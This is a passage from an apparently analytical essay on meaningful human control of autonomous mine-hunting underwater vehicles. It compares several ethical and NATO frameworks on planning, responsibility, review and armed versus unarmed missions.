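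They don't consider the higher-numbered patterns better, because these need more complex systems and make it harder to say who is responsible. Someone who controls a vehicle only indirectly can more easily deny responsibility for what it did. They also judged that the language models of the time were not good enough for the fifth pattern. Newer models may be good enough, but a slow acoustic link would still limit how often a person and a submerged vehicle could communicate.

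### What the planner has to foresee

In one example from van Diggelen and colleagues, an operator sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. The operator has made the moral decision in advance, so the drone does not have to. If the drone then meets an unexpected funeral procession, the operator may have lost meaningful control.

In a mine search, the equivalent surprise is usually a change in the water. If the change cut sonar range from 75 to 55 metres, for example, it would leave gaps between the paired lanes in the example box.

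The longer a mission lasts, the harder it is to foresee what will happen. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the Harpy, a weapon that circles for up to two hours in search of an enemy radar, as an example of prior control that can work. Its time limit means the operator has to predict only two hours ahead. The shortest search of the example box takes 18.5 hours, but the seabed changes more slowly than a battlefield, and planners can look up the tides.

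With 50-metre lanes, which leave no gaps at either sonar range, the planner only has to be right that the range will not fall below 55 metres and does not have to predict it exactly. In effect, the planner uses extra hours at sea to make up for not knowing the conditions.

Splitting the search into four dives of about 4.6 hours also helps, because analysts can check the sonar range after each dive and correct the next plan. Copying a quarter of the data takes only about half an hour, but the crew must launch and recover the vehicle three more times.

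Van Diggelen and colleagues' definition of success is flawed because it makes control depend on whether the operator's picture of the situation turned out to be accurate. Suppose two planners guess a range of 75 metres without measuring anything, and only one guess is right. On this definition, only the lucky planner had meaningful control. The unlucky planner could even use lack of control to excuse a careless guess. A better test is whether the planner had good grounds for the forecast, such as a measurement taken that morning, and left a margin for error.

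### What changes when the vehicle adapts

Goal-based control also requires the operator to understand the software, though not necessarily its code. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to using satellite navigation in a car, where the driver enters a destination and knows that the system will keep to roads and obey traffic rules.

The operator of an adaptive mine search should at least be able to say what the vehicle will do if the sonar range drops, the software marks 50 contacts, or a position fix fails. Gavriilidis and colleagues' attempts to predict the behaviour of SeeByte's software show how difficult this can be.

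A navy could test operators by showing them simulated situations and asking what the vehicle will do next. A short test would not prove much, because an operator who predicts 18 of 20 situations correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). The test would also have to include rare situations, since it is easy to predict that a vehicle on a clear lane will carry on surveying.

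Adaptation changes what the operator has to know. If the vehicle can narrow its own lanes, the planner has less need to forecast the sonar range, but must know whether the vehicle will then return late or leave part of the box unsearched. The more freedom the software has, the harder this is to know. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat precise actions and open goals as the two ends of a scale. The vehicle in Yordanova and Gips's trial could change only its lane spacing, so it was close to the precise-action end. The vehicle in Florida that left its lanes to follow a long object was much nearer the open-goal end.

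Their general advice is to use simpler patterns for risky, unpredictable tasks and more complex ones where communication is poor. Mine hunting is risky and unpredictable, and communication is poor, so the advice supports both choices. Short dives and narrow permissions are a reasonable compromise because they keep prior control relatively simple.

### The objection from responsibility

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, take a much stricter view. Their main concern is the responsibility gap, which arises when an autonomous system causes harm and it seems right to blame someone, but nobody had enough control over the system to deserve the blame. A standard example is the self-driving Uber car that hit a pedestrian. They think meaningful human control is the only answer so far, because it keeps a person close to each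 important decision.

Albrecht and colleagues compare three kinds of oversight from the European Commission's guidelines on AI. A person "in the loop" can intervene in every decision. A person "on the loop" helps with the design and monitors the system. A person "in command" decides only when and how to use it. They argue that the last kind is incompatible with meaningful human control, since nobody controls the decisions the system makes after launch. They call poor underwater communication a material barrier, because an operator cannot supervise a vehicle without a reliable link.

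If they are right, an AUV out of contact is not under meaningful human control during its dive, however carefully somebody planned it.

Defenders of prior control can reply that a vehicle on fixed lanes has few decisions left to make, because the planner chose every turn. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can remain in control of autonomous systems and responsible for them if they use the systems as extensions of their own will. An AUV that follows a list of waypoints fits this description well. Albrecht and colleagues could answer that an adaptive AUV fits it less well. If software decides which contacts get a second pass, its decisions affect whether the crew find a mine, and nobody can correct them during the dive.

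A second reply is that the most serious decision in a mine search, whether to open the channel, comes after the dive. A commander makes that decision with the sonar data on board the ship and time to ask questions. By Albrecht and colleagues' own standard, a person is in the loop for it.

This is the better reply, but it depends on what the commander knows. Albrecht and colleagues warn against "rubber stamping", in which a person approves a system's output without being able to judge it. They compare this to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, similarly argue that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have real control. A commander who sees only that the risk is 0.5 per cent is in a similar position. To make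 a real decision, the commander needs the map of gaps, the assumed number of mines and the power to order another search.

A better link would not by itself settle whether control is meaningful, because an operator who received every sonar image live could still rubber-stamp the software's marks. Experts sometimes give a machine's judgement more weight than their own.

### Relying on demonstrated safety

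Albrecht and colleagues accept that AUVs can be used with testing and strict rules in place of meaningful human control if the risk is demonstrably low and there are no special ethical concerns.

The main danger in a mine survey is a missed mine, so the demonstration would have to cover the quality of the search as well as the vehicle's behaviour.

Such a demonstration takes a lot of work. Suppose a crew lay dummy mines and the search finds every one. To be 95 per cent confident that it finds at least 95 per cent of such mines, they need a number of dummies *n* for which

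0.95<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05,

which means 59 in a row without a miss. For 90 per cent of mines, 29 would be enough. The result would apply only to similar mines on a similar seabed, so a navy would need separate trials for mud, sand and seagrass. The 2019 trial of Knifefish, in familiar conditions, could not have provided this assurance.

Demonstrated safety also leaves open who is responsible if a ship hits a mine even though the search passed its tests. People will want to know who decided that the tests were good enough. That person is further from the event than the mission's planner, but others can at least examine the decision.

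### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires anyone to intervene during an operation. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and recognised their own responsibility for it.

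These conditions rank the two kinds of mission differently. A search pattern is meant to cover the whole seabed. When the sonar range shrinks, a vehicle that keeps to fixed lanes misses parts of it, so it tracks the planner's reasons badly. An adaptive vehicle that moves its lanes closer together tracks them better. The fixed plan does better on tracing, because more people can understand it and predict its effects.

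Giving the software more freedom therefore makes one of the two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. For mine hunting, the best balance is probably to let the vehicle correct its lane spacing and little else. It can then adapt to the most likely change in underwater conditions, and an operator can still explain everything it might do.

Tracing is hard when many people contribute to a search. The planner knows the lanes, an engineer knows how the recognition software performs on small mines, and the intelligence staff know how weak the estimate of mine numbers is. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of van Diggelen's work, several people can exercise control at different moments. This describes a naval staff well, but it also means that nobody could understand the whole search. Naming one officer who must understand all the assumptions would be a simple safeguard.

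### Five elements of control

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) looked for common ground in official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021, and produced a framework of five elements for the person who decides to deploy an autonomous weapon. The right-hand column below applies these elements to a mine search.

| Element | Meaning | In a mine search |
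|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knowing the system, its surroundings and how they affect each other | Knowing how well this sonar works over this seabed today |
| Weaponeering | Choosing whether to use the system at all | Sending an AUV, a towed sonar with a live link, or neither |
| Context control | Limiting where, when and how the system acts | Setting the search box, time limit and permitted behaviours |
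| Prediction | Foreseeing the likely results | Estimating the clearance level and the danger of gaps |
| Accountability | Having someone who can fairly answer for the outcome | Naming the planner and the commander who accepted the risk |

The elements depend on one another. A planner who does not know the seabed cannot predict the result or choose sensible limits. Tighter limits can make up for weak knowledge; for example, a crew with a newly retrained recognition model could let it mark images but not redirect the vehicle.

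Kwik describes the choice of whether to use a system as the ultimate form of human control. Albrecht and colleagues say that someone who makes only this choice has no meaningful control. They disagree partly about what control is for. Kwik wants to know whether a commander can fairly be held responsible for the result, and a reckless choice of weapon is enough to make the commander responsible. Albrecht and colleagues also care about responsibility, but they think it requires involvement in the individual decision that caused the harm.

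Kwik addresses the responsibility gap by looking for a person who had both knowledge and a causal role. Suppose a planner knew that the sonar range had fallen to 55 metres the week before but planned for 75 without checking, and the vehicle missed a mine in one of the resulting gaps in sonar coverage. The planner knew enough to foresee the danger and caused the gap, so can be held responsible even without a live link to the vehicle.

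The answer works less well if the engineer knew that the software missed small mines but never told the planner, who then chose the plan without that knowledge. Kwik notes that some researchers want to hold whole organisations to account as well. That seems right here, since the failure was in how the navy passed on information.

A missed mine does not always mean that someone is to blame. If a commander accepts a 1 per cent risk of serious damage to the first ship through in each of a hundred operations, one such ship will be badly damaged on average, even if the estimates are right and everyone does their job. The commander should answer for accepting that risk, even though doing so may have been correct.

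The framework does not settle whether control requires a live link. Some sources insisted on one and others rejected the requirement, so Kwik included the requirement with a warning that opinions differ. Kwik also gave every statement equal weight, whoever made it. The five elements are therefore a good checklist of what people have asked for, but their popularity does not show that together they are enough for meaningful control.

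### Whether review counts as control

Review takes place after the vehicle has acted, but it can still change what people do next. In a mine search, the ship normally sails after the review, so review is more important than it is for most autonomous systems.

Under the same assumptions as before, if the sonar range in the paired-lanes example is 55 metres instead of 75, the clearance level falls from about 85 per cent to 59, and the risk to the first ship rises from about 3.7 per cent to 9.7. If analysts notice the shorter range in the images, the commander can keep the channel closed and send the vehicle back. The review is then control in any ordinary sense, because it prevents the ship from facing a risk that nobody accepted.

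If the ship sails first, analysts can use the same review only to explain what went wrong and improve the next mission. This can easily happen under a deadline like the one at Umm Qasr in 2003, which left less time than analysts would need to check all the images from the example search. A commander who sends the ship before the analysts finish has given up some control, perhaps for good reasons.

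Kwik includes assessment after use in the framework, mainly because any sound decision process needs feedback, but says that few sources mention it. One of the legal papers Kwik draws on treats learning from malfunctions as a form of control after use. Such learning gives a navy control over its future missions, but does little to help the crew of a ship that has already hit a mine.

Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, argue that the right kind of transparency depends on the setting. They recommend real-time explanations for underwater vehicles, which often have to decide quickly, and detailed audits before and after the mission for satellites, whose operators have hours or days to avoid a collision. A mine-hunting AUV seems closer to the satellite. It may have to decide quickly, but no operator can read its explanations until it surfaces, and there is usually time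 to study them before a ship sails. They also recommend showing confidence levels because a misclassified mine can kill people, which applies directly to mine-hunting AUVs.

Even a careful review cannot make up for what the vehicle never recorded, so review can add to prior control but not replace it.

### How far specialists agree

Some of this disagreement arises because people mean different things by control. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) interviewed 12 experts from Australia and the Netherlands. Three worked in philosophy, four in human factors, four in engineering and AI, and one in the military.

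The interviewers showed the experts eight systems, including a car, an armed drone and a computer virus. For three systems at a time, they asked how two were alike and different from the third. Each answer gave a contrast, or "construct", such as continuous control versus "set and forget". The experts produced 156 constructs, and the researchers grouped 111 of these into 17 common constructs. Another 26 came from only one person each, and the researchers set aside the rest as unclear.

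None of the 17 common constructs came up in all 12 interviews. The overlap between two experts' lists averaged 0.1755, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical lists. Two experts who each named ten constructs and had three in common would score about the same.

The experts probably disagreed less than this figure suggests. They were coming up with contrasts themselves, so someone who did not mention an idea may still have thought it important. The researchers also had no comparable figure from other fields.

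The ratings are more informative for mine hunting. Experts raised the timing of control 12 times and mostly agreed on which systems people control continuously and which they set and forget. Their ratings varied by an average of 0.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for how easily people could come to trust each system. This agreement on when people exercise control does not show that control at that time is enough. Only two constructs concerned the ability to abort. None of the eight systems worked under water, but one was a radar-hunting drone, which is out of contact after launch, like a submerged AUV.

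NATO's research group HFM-330 tried to bring these ideas together in NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, dated December 2025. NATO released the report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The report sorts control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by who exercises it (one person or several), and by whether it is direct or indirect. An AUV's mission plan therefore falls within NATO's idea of control. The report does not independently support van Diggelen's view, because the interview researchers drew on their experience in HFM-330.

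The group identified 17 methods for keeping control, from design guidelines to training, but found no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. It treats control as something organisations maintain throughout a system's life. In mine hunting, this would involve the engineers who retrain the recognition software and the officers who decide how much testing each version needs. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO paper that builds on the group's work, adds that the reasons for involving people vary by use and include performance and safety as well as law and ethics. In an unarmed survey, performance and safety matter most.

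### An unarmed survey and an armed vehicle

Tärnholm and Liwång (2022), in *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*, imagined two missions in which a small AUV spends three weeks without human contact. In the first, an unarmed vehicle watches ships at an enemy harbour. In the second, an armed vehicle attacks designated ships there. Both vehicles must pass a demilitarised zone and avoid interfering with a neutral country.

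They concluded that control of the unarmed vehicle matters mainly for the mission's success, since a small AUV can do little harm. Meaningful human control is vital for the armed vehicle, and the long delay between launch and attack makes the weapon more controversial.

The first conclusion doesn't fully apply to mine hunting, where poor data can endanger a ship. An unarmed survey therefore needs more control than the lack of a weapon suggests.

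The table applies each theory to a survey along fixed lanes and to an armed vehicle that selects and destroys mines by itself while out of contact with its operators. These applications are inferences, since neither case appears in the sources for the theories.

| Theory | Unarmed survey | Armed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Van Diggelen and colleagues | Meaningful if the planner foresees the sonar conditions | Operator must also foresee people nearby and what the software could mistake for a mine |
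| Albrecht and colleagues | Not meaningful during the dive, but possible when the commander opens the channel | Not meaningful, and much harder to justify as low-risk |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Easy to trace, but tracks reasons poorly if conditions change | Must respond to facts it may be unable to detect, such as a diver nearby |
| Kwik | Achievable through planning, limits and review | Achievable in principle with strict limits, if control does not require a live link |

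The armed vehicle is harder to justify under all four theories, mainly because it acts after the last human decision and nobody can review its choice before the explosion. After a survey, by contrast, a person decides whether to rely on the vehicle's work.

Tärnholm and Liwång recommend using unarmed vehicles first to learn how reliable they are and build trust. This makes sense for navigation and endurance, but hundreds of successful surveys would be little evidence that the software can judge when it is safe to fire. If a person fired the charge by coded signal, the software would not need to make that judgement.
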